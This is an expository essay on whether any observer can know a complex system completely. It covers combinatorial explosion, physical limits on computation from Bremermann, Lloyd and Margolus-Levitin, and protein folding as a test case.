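# Combinatorial and computational limits on what any observer can know about a system

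## What would it take to know a system completely?

Physics, theoretical computer science and cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things) all study the limits of what an observer can know about a complex system. Computing takes time, space and energy, and the number of things a system could do grows exponentially with the number of its parts. Some physicists and cyberneticians conclude from these two facts that no observer, human or machine, can know a complex system completely. This would apply to a gas, a brain or a computer program, and a regulator who demanded full knowledge of a large neural network could not get it. Whether the conclusion is correct depends a good deal on what "know" and "completely" mean.

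### Systems, states and observers

Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) defines a system as a list of variables chosen by the investigator. Ashby argued that pointing at an object is not enough to specify a system, because every material object has infinitely many variables. A pendulum has a length and a position, but also a temperature, an electrical conductivity and a film of bacteria. He also showed why the choice of variables matters. Suppose someone pulls a 40 cm pendulum 30° to one side, releases it and records its angle every quarter-second as 30°, 10° and –24°. If the same pendulum is released from rest at 10°, it is at 3° a quarter-second later. An angle of 10° is followed by –24° in the first case and 3° in the second, so the angle alone is not enough to predict the next angle. Adding angular velocity to the list makes the next angle predictable.

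A system's state is the values of all its listed variables at one moment, and its state space is the set of all states it could be in. An observer is anything physical that gathers and processes information about the system, whether a person, an institution or a machine. Under Ashby's definition, knowledge of a system can be complete only relative to a list of variables. In his example, a family of five is a system of five parts or of 10^25 atoms, depending on the observer.

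A row of on-off switches has one state for each combination of settings, so every added switch doubles the number of states. Ten switches have 1,024 states, 20 have about a million, and 300 have about 10^90. An observer who had examined a billion states every second since the Big Bang would by now have covered all the states of only 88 switches. This growth, usually called combinatorial explosion, makes exhaustive inspection (examining every possible case one by one) impractical even for fairly small systems.

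### Five things people call knowing

Exhaustive inspection is only one route to knowledge, however, and people who speak of knowing a system may mean any of the following:

- listing every state the system could be in;
- predicting one run, that is, what the system will do from one given starting state;
- proving a property of all runs, for example that a certain failure never happens;
- answering any well-posed question about the system on demand;
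- having a short account that makes sense of what the system does.

Knowing a system completely, in the strict sense, means being able to answer any question about it on demand. Other kinds of knowledge are worth having even without this ability, and an observer can have some of them but not others.

A system has structure when some regularity lets an observer settle many cases without examining each. Consider addition on a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display. The user can key in 10^8 different numbers, which makes 10^16 possible sums. Listing them at one a second would take over 300 million years, though a schoolchild can predict any single sum with pencil and paper. Suppose an engineer has the circuit diagram, and it shows that the calculator adds column by column, using a copy of the same small circuit for each. That circuit takes in two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so it has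 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible inputs. If the engineer checks all 200 and confirms that each column passes its carry to the next, she has proved that all 10^16 sums come out right, except those too long for the display. The repeated circuit is the structure that makes 200 checks enough. Her proof covers only the design, so it doesn't rule out a physical fault such as a cracked solder joint.

A user without the diagram has only black-box access, meaning she can choose inputs and see outputs but can't see the inner workings. She can test any sum she likes, but she can't rule out a wrong result for a pair of numbers she hasn't tried. Right answers also don't amount to an explanation. Someone who had a printed table of every sum but had never heard of carrying could answer any addition question without knowing what the machine was doing. A child who understands carrying knows the short explanation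 of how the machine adds, but may still get a long sum wrong.

Answering questions on demand is the hardest of the five, because a question can require working back from an output to its inputs. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes one press of a calculator key, but finding which two four-digit numbers gave a certain eight-digit product may take up to 9,000 trial divisions by the crudest method.

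Blundell (2016), in *Emergence, causation and storytelling*, finds a similar separation in the game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. Life consists of a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives and any other live cell dies, while a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. These rules fully determine how the grid changes. One pattern, the "Canada goose", flies diagonally across the grid, advancing one cell sideways and one cell up or down every four steps. Blundell estimates that all the computers on Earth could not store even one configuration of a grid of 10^12 by 10^12 cells, so nobody can simulate a run. But anyone can work out from the goose's speed that it needs 4 × 10^12 steps to fly from corner to corner. This prediction holds only if the goose is intact and nothing is in its way, since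 removing a single cell makes it fall apart soon after take-off, and when travelling patterns collide the outcome depends on their exact starting positions.

### Laplace's demon

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic description of an observer with no such limits. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902, translated from the 1814 work), he imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and that was "sufficiently vast to submit these data to analysis". Nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the past and the future alike. Later writers named it Laplace's demon.

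*Living Together* (2017) says Laplace's demon would need a model of how the world works, data on its present state, and the computing power to derive predictions from them. Even with a perfect model and perfect data, the computation may be exponentially long. Laplace himself gave an example of how much computation a prediction can take. Halley had worked out that the comets seen in 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same one, and had predicted its return for around the start of 1759. To narrow the date for this single comet, Alexis Clairaut had to calculate how just two planets, Jupiter and Saturn, would disturb its path, which took what Laplace called "immense calculations".

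Laplace wrote that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from the demon, and he then turned to probability as the way to reason from partial knowledge. *Living Together* calls the demon a straw man, which seems too strong, since Laplace also treats it as the ideal that astronomy feebly approaches. Laplace did not prove that the world is as predictable as the demon requires. According to *On the origins and foundations of Laplacian determinism* (van Strien, 2014), his determinism rested on philosophical principles, chiefly that nothing happens without a sufficient reason, and the mathematical theorem that would have supported it came only later.

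Blundell asks what would happen if Laplace's demon, which observes the world from no particular place, had to be built. A physical demon would be made of atoms, and could have no more of them than the observable universe contains. He concludes that the whole universe lacks the resources to run a demon able to analyse "even a relatively limited macroscopic physical system". His reason is combinatorial. An ordinary amount of matter contains something like 10^23 particles, roughly the number of molecules in half a teaspoon of water. Physicists who study such matter often have to deal with numbers such as 10^23 factorial, the number of ways that many things can be arranged in a row. This number exceeds ten to the power of 10^24, and is vastly larger than the number of particles in the universe.

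The claim holds for listing the arrangements, but less clearly for predicting what the system will do. No universe could hold a list of all 10^23 factorial arrangements. But to predict one run of a gas obeying Newton's laws, a demon would only have to follow one arrangement through time, and a list of 10^23 positions is far shorter. Quantum mechanics gives Blundell's claim some support, because writing down the general quantum state of n two-valued particles takes about 2^n numbers, so the description of even a single run can grow exponentially with the number of particles. Without some such addition, the factorial shows only that the demon cannot list the states, not that it cannot predict.

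### The argument in four steps

Ashby had a more modest notion of a system too big to know. He called a system "very large" when it defeats some definite observer with definite resources, who cannot observe it completely, or control it completely, or carry out the calculations for predicting it. A gas was very large for a nineteenth-century physicist. The stronger argument replaces this particular observer with the best-equipped one that physical law permits. Davies, in *Emergent Biological Principles and the Computational Properties of the Universe*, comes closest to setting it out in full, and it runs as follows:

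1. To know a system an observer must compute, and computing is a physical process.
2. Physical law puts a ceiling on the number of operations any observer can carry out.
3. Complete knowledge of a complex system takes more operations than that.
4. Therefore no observer can have complete knowledge of a complex system.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Premise 1 goes back to the physicist Rolf Landauer, who insisted that information is physical, so something has to embody it, whether paper, a chip or a brain. An observer who watches the system instead of computing its behaviour sees only one run, only as fast as it happens, and still needs memory to record it. Premise 2 depends on cosmology. Davies grants that some models of the universe have no ceiling, but on the models that observation favoured when he wrote, he estimates that the universe can have processed about 10^120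 bits so far.

Following Landauer, Davies also holds that a calculation which nothing in the universe could perform has no legitimate place in physics, and that this leaves room for new laws at higher levels of complexity, perhaps starting at the level of a small protein. A reader may reject both claims and still accept all four steps of the argument about knowledge above.

The argument relies mainly on premise 3, whose truth depends on the kind of knowledge in question. If complete knowledge means a list of states, the premise is almost trivially true, because about 400 switches have more states than Davies's 10^120. If it means proving that a given property holds in every run, the calculator is a counterexample to any general rule that many cases need many operations. Ashby made the same point about his own theorems, which hold for systems of every size because they do not examine the parts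 one at a time.

Whether an observer could answer any question on demand is more complicated. An observer who knows the rule need not store what each of the 10^90 states of 300 switches will do next, because she can work out each answer when asked. The number of possible questions therefore doesn't measure the difficulty. But some single questions are about all the states at once, such as whether any setting sets off the alarm, and these may take a great deal of computation. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* (Wolpert, 2000) identifies a different obstacle. It proves that if the universe could contain more than one copy of a computer, that computer cannot correctly answer every computational question about the physical world. The proof assumes nothing about how powerful the computer is, so it would hold even if premise 2 were false. It does not show that any particular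 system, such as a calculator or a gas, is unknowable.

### How hard is a hard question?

Testing premise 3 on anything more complicated than a calculator requires a way to describe difficulty. Computer scientists describe it by how the number of steps grows with the size n of the problem. Comparing every pair in a group of n items takes roughly n² steps. Growth like this, where n is raised to a fixed power, is called polynomial. Trying every setting of n on-off switches takes 2^n steps, which is exponential growth. At a billion steps a second and n = 100, the comparisons take ten microseconds, while trying all the settings takes forty trillion years. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only ten more switches in the same time, so faster hardware barely helps with the exponential task. As a rule of thumb, polynomial problems are feasible and exponential ones are infeasible, but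 a polynomial with a large enough power is also infeasible in practice, and an exponential that grows slowly may remain manageable until n is quite large.

These counts usually refer to the worst case, the hardest instance of a given size. Quicksort, a common sorting method, picks one item, splits the rest into smaller and larger, and repeats this on each part. For a thousand numbers in random order, it needs about 11,000 comparisons. If it happens to pick the smallest or largest remaining item every time, it needs about 500,000. An observer who knew only the worst case would have a poor idea of how many comparisons quicksort usually needs.

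For many questions about systems, an answer is easy to check but seems hard to find. A lamp might be wired to a row of switches so that it lights only if a whole set of conditions hold together, each of the form "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 3 is on". Checking whether a proposed setting lights the lamp is quick. Finding one by trial can take up to eight attempts with three switches and up to about 10^90 with three hundred. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed proof of "yes" takes only polynomial time to check. Deciding whether any setting lights the lamp is in NP. It is also NP-complete, which means that every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. A polynomial-time method for the lamp problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, though most specialists believe none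 does.

NP-completeness therefore supports premise 3 less than it may seem to. The hardest instances require a lot of computation only if the specialists are right, and NP-completeness doesn't show how common those instances are. Programs for lamp-type problems routinely solve very large ones from engineering, because real circuits are seldom among the hardest cases.

A problem is intractable if an algorithm could solve it in principle but would need resources that grow too fast for anyone to supply. Mathematicians have proved unconditionally that deciding which statements about whole numbers and addition are true is intractable in the worst case, though programs handle most instances in reasonable time. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in all cases, whatever its resources. The standard example is deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop. Running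 the program gives the answer if it stops, but a program still running after a year may stop tomorrow or never. Patterns in the game of Life can form a working computer, so, as Blundell notes, some starting patterns have an undecidable outcome.

For 300 switches that follow a fixed rule, an observer can always answer the corresponding question by running the system for long enough. The row has only 2^300 states, so within that many steps it must either come to rest or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats the same loop forever. Undecidability requires unlimited memory or an unlimited grid, and where it occurs, raising the limit on computing would make no difference. The four-step argument is about intractability, so its strength depends on how high that limit is.

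## How much computing does physics allow?

Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley, made an early estimate of that limit in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962). He conjectured that no data-processing system, living or artificial, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass. The mass includes the power supply, and processing a bit means sending it through some channel inside the system.

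Bremermann assumed that a machine represents information with energy. A machine of mass m has at most mc² of energy to use. If its instruments can distinguish energies only to within ΔE, it can hold the most information by using many markers, each with either no energy or one portion ΔE, which gives mc²/ΔE bits. Bremermann took Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that measuring an energy to within ΔE takes a time of at least h/ΔE, where h is Planck's constant. Dividing the number of bits by this time cancels ΔE and leaves a maximum of mc²/h bits per second. For one gram this is 1.4 × 10^47, which he rounded up.

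By Bremermann's estimate, a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process no more than about 10^93 bits. He compared this with the roughly 10^120 possible sequences of moves in chess and the 10^3000 black-and-white patterns on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. He concluded that faster computers alone would not solve the difficulties researchers were having with pattern recognition and theorem proving.

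Bremermann thought his figure was too high for a real machine, which must use some of its mass for measuring apparatus, but he admitted that his argument did not cover every complication. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), reports three criticisms of the argument. The first is that Bremermann misread the uncertainty principle, because an observer can measure energy both quickly and accurately. The others are that he ignored nonlinear effects in communication and overlooked that distinct states can share the same energy.

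### Energy limits speed

According to Lloyd, the correct reading of the uncertainty principle is that it limits how fast a system can change. A system whose energy has a spread of ΔE needs at least a time of h/4ΔE to reach an orthogonal state, meaning one that a measurement could distinguish with certainty from the starting state. This limit alone does not tie speed to the amount of energy, since a system with little energy on average can still have a very wide spread.

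Margolus and Levitin closed this loophole in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998). They proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, takes at least h/4E to reach an orthogonal state, however wide the spread of energies. A quantum state combines parts with definite energies E₁, E₂ and so on, in proportions p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1. The phase of each part rotates at a rate proportional to its energy, so the overlap between the state at time t and the starting state is the sum of the terms pₙ(cos xₙ – i sin xₙ), where xₙ = 2πEₙt/h. The states are orthogonal when this sum is zero, so the cosines and the sines, weighted by the pₙ, must each add up to zero. For any x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 – (2/π)(x + sin x). Weighting this inequality by pₙ and adding it up over all the parts gives 0 ≥ 1 – 4Et/h, so t ≥ h/4E.

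The maximum rate is 2E/(πħ) changes per second, where ħ is h/2π. A system can reach this rate only by alternating between two states. A system that runs through a long series of different states can change at most half as fast, so by Margolus and Levitin's count, adding one joule to a computer can add at most about 3 × 10^33 operations per second.

Lloyd used the theorem to derive a limit on computing speed. Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 takes it to an orthogonal state, so he took h/(4E) as the shortest time for any logical operation. One kilogram of matter has an energy of 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. This is exactly four times Bremermann's figure of mc²/h, which was therefore nearly right even though his derivation was faulty.

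Adding hardware does not raise the maximum number of operations per second unless it also adds energy. Suppose a machine divides its energy E equally among N logic gates, the devices that carry out single operations. Each gate then has energy E/N and runs N times slower than a single gate with all the energy would, so the N gates together still perform 2E/πħ operations per second. Parallel machines finish some tasks sooner because those tasks suit parallel processing, but the limit on operations per second per kilogram is the same.

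### Entropy limits memory, and erasing costs heat

A system that can be in W distinguishable states can store log₂ W bits. Its entropy is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so its maximum memory is S/(k ln 2) bits. Lloyd estimated this maximum for a kilogram of matter confined to a litre by assuming that all the matter had turned into radiation. He got 2.1 × 10^31 bits at a temperature of about 600 million degrees, and wrote that a memory in that condition would look like a thermonuclear explosion.

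The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a more general limit. A region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits. For a kilogram in a litre, the limit is about 10^42 bits, far more than Lloyd's estimate, and only a black hole reaches it. Compressing the kilogram into a black hole would shrink R so much that it could hold only 3.8 × 10^16 bits, though the number of operations per second would stay the same.

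Heat sets a further limit. In the 1950s John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation at temperature T must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat. Landauer showed that this minimum applies only to operations that lose information. An operation such as NOT is reversible, since its output determines its input, and in principle it need not give off any heat. Erasing a bit turns both 0 and 1 into 0, but the laws of motion never merge two states into one, so the lost distinction ends up in the random movement of molecules. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^–21 joules per erased bit.

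Lloyd did not expect anyone to build a computer that reaches these limits. His kilogram machine would have to correct its errors, which means erasing them, and it would overheat if it made more than about one error in 10^10 operations. Even at that rate it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun. A kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit per atomic nucleus might manage 10^40 operations per second. Conventional computers are far slower still, because nearly all their energy is in the form of mass, where it can't be used for computing, and they use billions of electrons to store one bit.

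### The universe as the largest possible computer

In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd applied the same limits to everything within the distance light could have travelled since the Big Bang. He multiplied the energy of all the matter in that volume by the age of the universe and divided by ħ, ignoring small numerical factors. The result is about 10^120 operations, the same figure as Davies's. Matter and radiation could store about 10^90 bits. If gravity can also store information, the maximum rises to about 10^120 bits, but Lloyd cautioned that a proper calculation would need a quantum theory of gravity, which physicists do not yet have.

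These figures are for the past, and an observer who can wait might be able to compute more. The physicist Freeman Dyson calculated that life in an endlessly expanding universe could process an unlimited amount of information with a finite supply of energy. The later discovery that the expansion is accelerating changed the calculation. In an accelerating universe, every observer has a horizon, a distance beyond which events can never affect them.

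Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), calculated how much computing the horizon would allow such an observer. They imagined her sending out self-replicating machines at close to the speed of light, which turn the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Only matter within half the distance to the horizon is worth collecting, and the radiation loses energy on the way back. She would receive 1/64 of the energy inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. The horizon itself gives off heat at a few times 10^–30 of a degree above absolute zero, and she cannot cool her computer below that temperature without spending energy. Processing each bit at that temperature takes kT ln 2 of energy, so her supply lets her process 1.35 × 10^120 bits in the whole of the future. If the machines instead computed where they were and sent back only results, the total would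 be about a sixth as much, because each machine has limited time before it loses contact.

The two figures of about 10^120 are not fully independent, because both derive from the square of the ratio of the age of the universe to the Planck time. The Planck time, about 5 × 10^–44 seconds, is the scale at which gravity and quantum effects become equally important.

### About 400 parts use up the budget

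Suppose an observer must spend at least one operation, or one bit, on each state of a system made of two-state parts. The table gives the largest such system she could handle with various computers.

| Computer | Operations or bits | Two-state parts |
|---|---|---|
| All computers built up to 2001, on a high estimate | 2 × 10^31 | about 104 |
| One kilogram at the physical limit, for one year | 1.7 × 10^58 | about 193 |
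| The mass of the Earth, for the age of the Earth | 10^93 | about 309 |
| The universe since the Big Bang | 10^120 | about 399 |
| One observer's entire future | 1.35 × 10^120 | about 399 |

The last column hardly depends on the physics, since a factor of a thousand in the number of operations changes the number of parts by only ten. *The Observer World* (2026), for example, puts the universe's total at 10^121 operations, which adds three or four parts to the 399. The whole universe could perform 10^89 times as many operations as all the computers built up to 2001, but it could handle only about four times as many parts.

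Cyberneticians call a problem transcomputational if it requires processing more than 10^93 bits, the limit for Bremermann's Earth-sized computer. Testing every combination of inputs to a circuit with 309 on-off inputs is transcomputational. Bremermann's own example, finding the best setting of 300 binary variables by trying them all, is below the limit, since 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90.

Ashby brought the limit into cybernetics in 1964. *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes* (Fischer, 2018) reports his argument that "Everything material stops at 10^100", and that systems theorists regularly face problems far larger than this. His example was a square of 20 by 20 lamps, each on or off, which has 2^400 patterns. An observer sorting these patterns into two classes would have to choose among 2^(2^400) ways of doing it. Ashby pointed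 out that this number has too many digits to write out, even with all the atoms in the universe.

The cybernetician Ranulph Glanville later used the lamps to argue that nobody could fully control even a modest system. He relied on Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a controller needs at least as many states as the thing it controls. Fischer objects that having enough states is different from going through them all. His computer screen has over five million pixels, so it can show vastly more pictures than the lamps have patterns, yet a portable machine controls it completely 60 times a second. The machine sets each pixel separately, without listing the possible pictures. Fischer's objection seems right, but it does not change the limit on exhaustive inspection.

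### Reversible and quantum computers

Reversible computing does not raise Lloyd's limit of 10^120 operations for the universe so far. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a machine can carry out any computation using only reversible operations, so it can in principle avoid the energy loss that Landauer's principle requires for erasing information. But Lloyd's figure depends only on the speed limit and the time elapsed, and a reversible operation takes as long as any other.

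Krauss and Starkman's ceiling on an observer's future computing is less secure than the ceiling on the past, because they assumed that every bit requires kT ln 2 of energy. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) allows at most 5 × 10^122 irreversible operations within the horizon, ever, and at most 2.3 × 10^103 operations of any kind per second. A reversible computer running at that top rate would pass the irreversible total after about 700 billion years, and the speed limit would not prevent it from continuing. It would need to make almost no errors, because correcting an error erases information. Running longer would help little, however, because adding a hundred parts to the system being studied multiplies the time needed by 10^30.

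Quantum search raises the threshold more. Grover's algorithm, which runs on a quantum computer, finds one case with a desired property among N cases in roughly √N steps. For 800 two-state parts, N is 2^800 and √N is 2^400, so the threshold roughly doubles from 400 parts to 800. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum method does better if it can only test whether a case has the property. Grover's algorithm doesn't help an observer who wants a list of all N cases, since the list is as long as before.

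Even this threshold assumes that every step of the search counts as one operation under the speed limit. *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* (2026) shows that this is doubtful because a quantum computer can carry out the search as one slow, continuous change, reaching an orthogonal state only once, at the end. The Margolus-Levitin theorem gives no strict limit on such a process.

### Does every operation need an orthogonal state?

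Two papers from 2017 made this doubt precise. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan described a quantum computer that carries out any number of operations while passing through only about three orthogonal states. The computer has a built-in clock that records how many operations it has performed. The clock starts in a combination of many readings at once, like a long train covering many points on a track. The train has to move its whole length before its position is completely distinct from where it began, and by then the computer has performed as many operations as there were readings in the combination. Jordan added idle steps at both ends of the track, so that the computation has not begun at the start and has very probably finished at the end. A longer computation needs less energy to run at a given speed.

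Jordan concluded that energy alone does not limit the speed of computing, though he thought it unlikely that our universe allows unlimited speed. In his design, the forces between the parts have a fixed strength, and the computer uses ever less energy but does not get ever faster. He left open whether some other design could gain speed without limit while keeping both the energy and the forces bounded, and whether such a computer could tolerate noise. He also suggested that a speed limit might follow from two further assumptions, that signals cannot travel faster than light and that a given volume can hold only so many quantum bits.

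*Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (Sinitsyn, 2017) gives a smaller example. A machine reads a long string of 0s and 1s and has to name one number, either 0 or n, that is *not* the remainder when the count of 1s is divided by 2n. An ordinary computer keeps a running count, and every update flips at least one bit. Sinitsyn instead used a single quantum bit, which can be pictured as an arrow that turns by 1/n of a half-circle for every 1. Each turn can be n times faster than a full flip at the same energy. Neighbouring positions of the arrow are not orthogonal, so no measurement could reliably read off the count along the way. But the arrow points in opposite directions for 0 and n, so one measurement at the end always rules out one of them. The task is artificial, and the speed comes from giving up every intermediate result, but it is still a computation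 whose steps are faster than the supposed limit.

Physicists have not settled on one interpretation of the theorem. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) reports Jordan's conclusion that a realistic limit needs assumptions beyond energy. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) still treats 2E/πħ as the maximum number of logical operations per second. *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation* suggests identifying energy with the rate of computing, if "amount of computing" can be suitably defined. Part of the dispute is about what to count. The theorem limits the number of distinguishable states a system passes through, but Jordan's example shows that the number of useful steps can be larger.

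The dispute matters less for exhaustive inspection than one might expect. Suppose we drop the energy limit and allow one operation in every cube one Planck length wide (1.6 × 10^–35 metres), in every Planck time since the Big Bang. This allowance is very generous, and present theories break down at this scale. It comes to about 10^244 operations, enough for an observer to go through the states of about 810 two-state parts. *Probing the Planck scale with quantum computation* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 2^806 operations, and attributes the difference from smaller estimates to counting classical rather than quantum operations. Quantum search would raise the threshold to roughly 1,600 parts, the number of dots in a black-and-white picture 40 dots square.

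### From computing to knowing

Premise 2 of the four-step argument, that physical law limits the number of operations, is fairly well supported for any observer who has existed so far. This is a limit on machines, but some physicists have drawn conclusions from it about what there is to know. Landauer, for example, held that impossible calculations have no place in physics. If he is right, a law that needs 10^200 operations to predict a system's behaviour does not really predict it.

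*Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* (Beenakker, 2007) uses the limit on computation to define physics. It proposes that physics covers what can be computed in the age of the universe, and that everything else is metaphysics. The proposal addresses the philosopher Carl Hempel's question of where physics ends and metaphysics begins. Defining physics as what physicists have discovered so far excludes things they will explain later, but defining it as whatever they will eventually discover leaves the boundary unknown. An all-knowing God with infinite computing power falls outside physics by Beenakker's test. He accepted that if the universe could compute without limit over its lifetime, nothing would be left for metaphysics.

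The proposal gives a definite number where Hempel had none, but its boundary between physical and metaphysical questions moves over time. Lloyd's total grows with the square of the universe's age, so it will be four times larger when the universe is twice as old. Better methods also move the boundary. Suppose the only known way to find out whether some setting of 500 switches lights a lamp is to try every setting. The question would be metaphysical until someone found a shortcut, which would make it physical even though nothing about the lamp had changed.

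A more basic reply is that a statement need not be computable to be true. For example, every known method of finding the 10^130th decimal digit of pi would take more than 10^120 operations, so perhaps nobody will ever learn what it is. In ordinary mathematics, the statement that this digit is a 7 is nevertheless already either true or false. Likewise, either some setting lights the lamp or none does, whether or not anyone could finish checking. This reply does not refute Landauer's view if that view is only a rule about which calculations physicists should rely on. If it is a claim about which facts exist, it needs a further argument that some observer must be able to learn every fact, and the limits on computing do not provide that argument.

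Landauer's view would also weaken the case that complete knowledge is impossible. *The Observer World* concludes that no physical observer can be complete, because none could hold more than about 10^122 bits. But this limit makes an observer's knowledge incomplete only if there are answers she is missing. If a question that nothing could compute is not a legitimate question, then failing to answer it leaves no gap in what she knows. The four-step argument therefore works better for someone who rejects Landauer's stricter claim and accepts that nobody will ever be able to work out some truths.

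## Does a vast number of cases make a system unknowable?

Premise 3 is that complete knowledge of a complex system takes more operations than physical law allows. Davies used proteins to try to work out how large a real system has to be before this happens. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a chemical reaction because its folded shape fits the molecules that react. Davies asked whether anyone could deduce an enzyme's effect by applying the laws of physics to its chain of amino acids.

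### Davies counted every possible protein

A chain of n amino acids can have any of 20^n sequences. Davies assumed that each amino acid can point in about five directions, which gives each sequence 5^n possible shapes. Multiplying the two gives 100^n possible molecules, which exceeds 10^120, his limit for the universe, when n is more than 60.

Davies conceded that this probably overstated the size of the search. Only a tiny fraction of the shapes are stable, and approximate methods can shorten the calculation. Real proteins also fold much faster than they could if they visited every shape, so folding must use short cuts, and he accepted that a calculation could use them too. He therefore counted the sequences alone, without the shapes. A protein of n amino acids has 20^n possible sequences, which is more than 10^120 when n is more than 92, so he put the threshold somewhere between 60 and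 92 amino acids. Real proteins have between about 60 and 1,000. Davies found it striking that a limit from cosmology came so close to the size of real proteins, and he took this as support for the view that biology has organizing principles of its own, which nobody could derive from physics.

Both of Davies's thresholds count all the proteins of a given length. A biochemist who wants to know what one enzyme does usually knows its sequence already, so she only has to consider its 5^n possible shapes. Their number exceeds 10^120 only if the chain has more than 171 amino acids. When Davies left out the shapes, he removed the only part of the count that matters to her. By the same reasoning, nobody could predict a single sum on a calculator with a 61-digit display, because it allows 10^122 different additions. The full count matters for questions about all possible chains, such as which chain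 of 100 amino acids would best digest a certain plastic.

The figure of 171 is also rough, because it depends on how finely one divides the shapes. Ivankov and Finkelstein (2020), in *Solution of Levinthal’s Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times*, report that an amino acid in a chain has at least two possible arrangements and about ten on average. With two arrangements each, the threshold would be 399 amino acids, and with ten it would be 120. These thresholds are for going through all the shapes one by one, which proteins don't do.

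### How proteins fold without trying every shape

The molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal drew attention to this long before Davies. In *How to Fold Graciously*, Levinthal (1969) estimated that a protein of 150 amino acids had 10^300 possible configurations. Such a protein folds in a few seconds, in which time it could try at most about 10^8 of them. The puzzle of how it finds the right one so quickly became known as Levinthal's paradox. Levinthal did not think it was much of a paradox. He suggested that neighbouring amino acids quickly form stable local arrangements, which then guide the rest of the folding.

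A small preference for the right local arrangement is enough to shorten the search enormously. In *Levinthal's paradox*, Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992) found that, in a simple model, the search takes a biologically realistic time if locally unfavourable arrangements have a few kT more energy, where kT is the typical energy of random thermal motion. Suppose that a chain has 100 links, each either right or wrong. If both positions are equally likely, all the links are right at once only one time in 2^100, or about 10^30. If a wrong position has 3 kT more energy than the right one, it is about 20 times rarer, and all 100 links are right about one time in 130.

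Rose, in *Protein folding*, considers Zwanzig's answer satisfactory. Ivankov and Finkelstein think that more is needed, because proteins can also fold in conditions where the folded and unfolded forms are equally stable, and an explanation in which every step makes the protein more stable cannot account for this. In their own theory, a small part of the chain folds first and then grows. Each amino acid that joins it loses freedom of movement but gains binding energy, and these almost cancel out. The energy barrier comes mainly from the surface between the folded and unfolded parts. For a chain of L amino acids, this surface grows as L^(2/3), and the folding time is roughly

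t ≈ τ × exp[(1 ± 0.5) × L^(2/3)],

where τ is 1 to 10 nanoseconds. If τ is 10 nanoseconds, a chain of 100 amino acids takes between half a millisecond and 12 days, depending on how tangled its final shape is. In normal biological conditions the folded form is more stable, which can make folding up to 100,000 times faster. Trying 2^100 shapes at one per picosecond would take over ten billion years.

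Ivankov and Finkelstein get a similar result by counting larger pieces. Stretches of a protein chain form coils and strands, and a chain of 100 amino acids has at most about seven of these. There are at most about 100^7, or 10^14, ways to pack them together. Counting amino acids one at a time gave at least 10^30 cases for the same chain, so counting the larger pieces reduces the number by a factor of at least about 10^16.

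The folding time given by their formula still grows faster than any polynomial, so a long enough chain would take too long to fold as a single compact unit. Ivankov and Finkelstein note that units of more than about 500 amino acids do not occur, and that longer proteins fold in several separate sections. Evolution seems to have kept only the proteins for which the search is easy. Levinthal himself asked whether a random chain of 150 amino acids would need to have a unique fold, and answered "Probably not."

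### Hard in theory, often easy in practice

Computer scientists have nevertheless proved that folding is hard in the worst case. In *On the Complexity of Protein Folding*, Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues studied a very simplified model in which a protein is a string of 0s and 1s laid out on a square grid. The 1s stand for amino acids that avoid water and so tend to cluster. A fold scores a point for each pair of 1s that are neighbours on the grid but not in the string, and the problem is to find the fold with the highest score. They proved that this problem, like the lamp problem, is NP-complete. *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction* gives similar results for finding a molecule's lowest-energy arrangement.

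The theorem by Crescenzi and colleagues concerns the hardest strings, which they had to construct specially. They proved it by translating another hard problem, finding a route that visits every point of a network once, into a folding problem. For a network of ten points, the resulting string has more than 10^16 symbols. They presented the theorem as a more compelling version of Levinthal's paradox, but we can infer very little from it about a protein of 200 amino acids.

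An observer who found no shortcut could still simulate the protein. Suppose she simulates 100,000 atoms, including the surrounding water, in steps of 10^-15 seconds, and spends a thousand operations on every pair of atoms at each step. Simulating one second of folding would take roughly 10^28 operations. That would occupy one of today's largest supercomputers for centuries, but it is far less than 10^120. If classical physics describes the forces well enough, as this estimate assumes, premise 3 is false for the question of how an ordinary protein folds.

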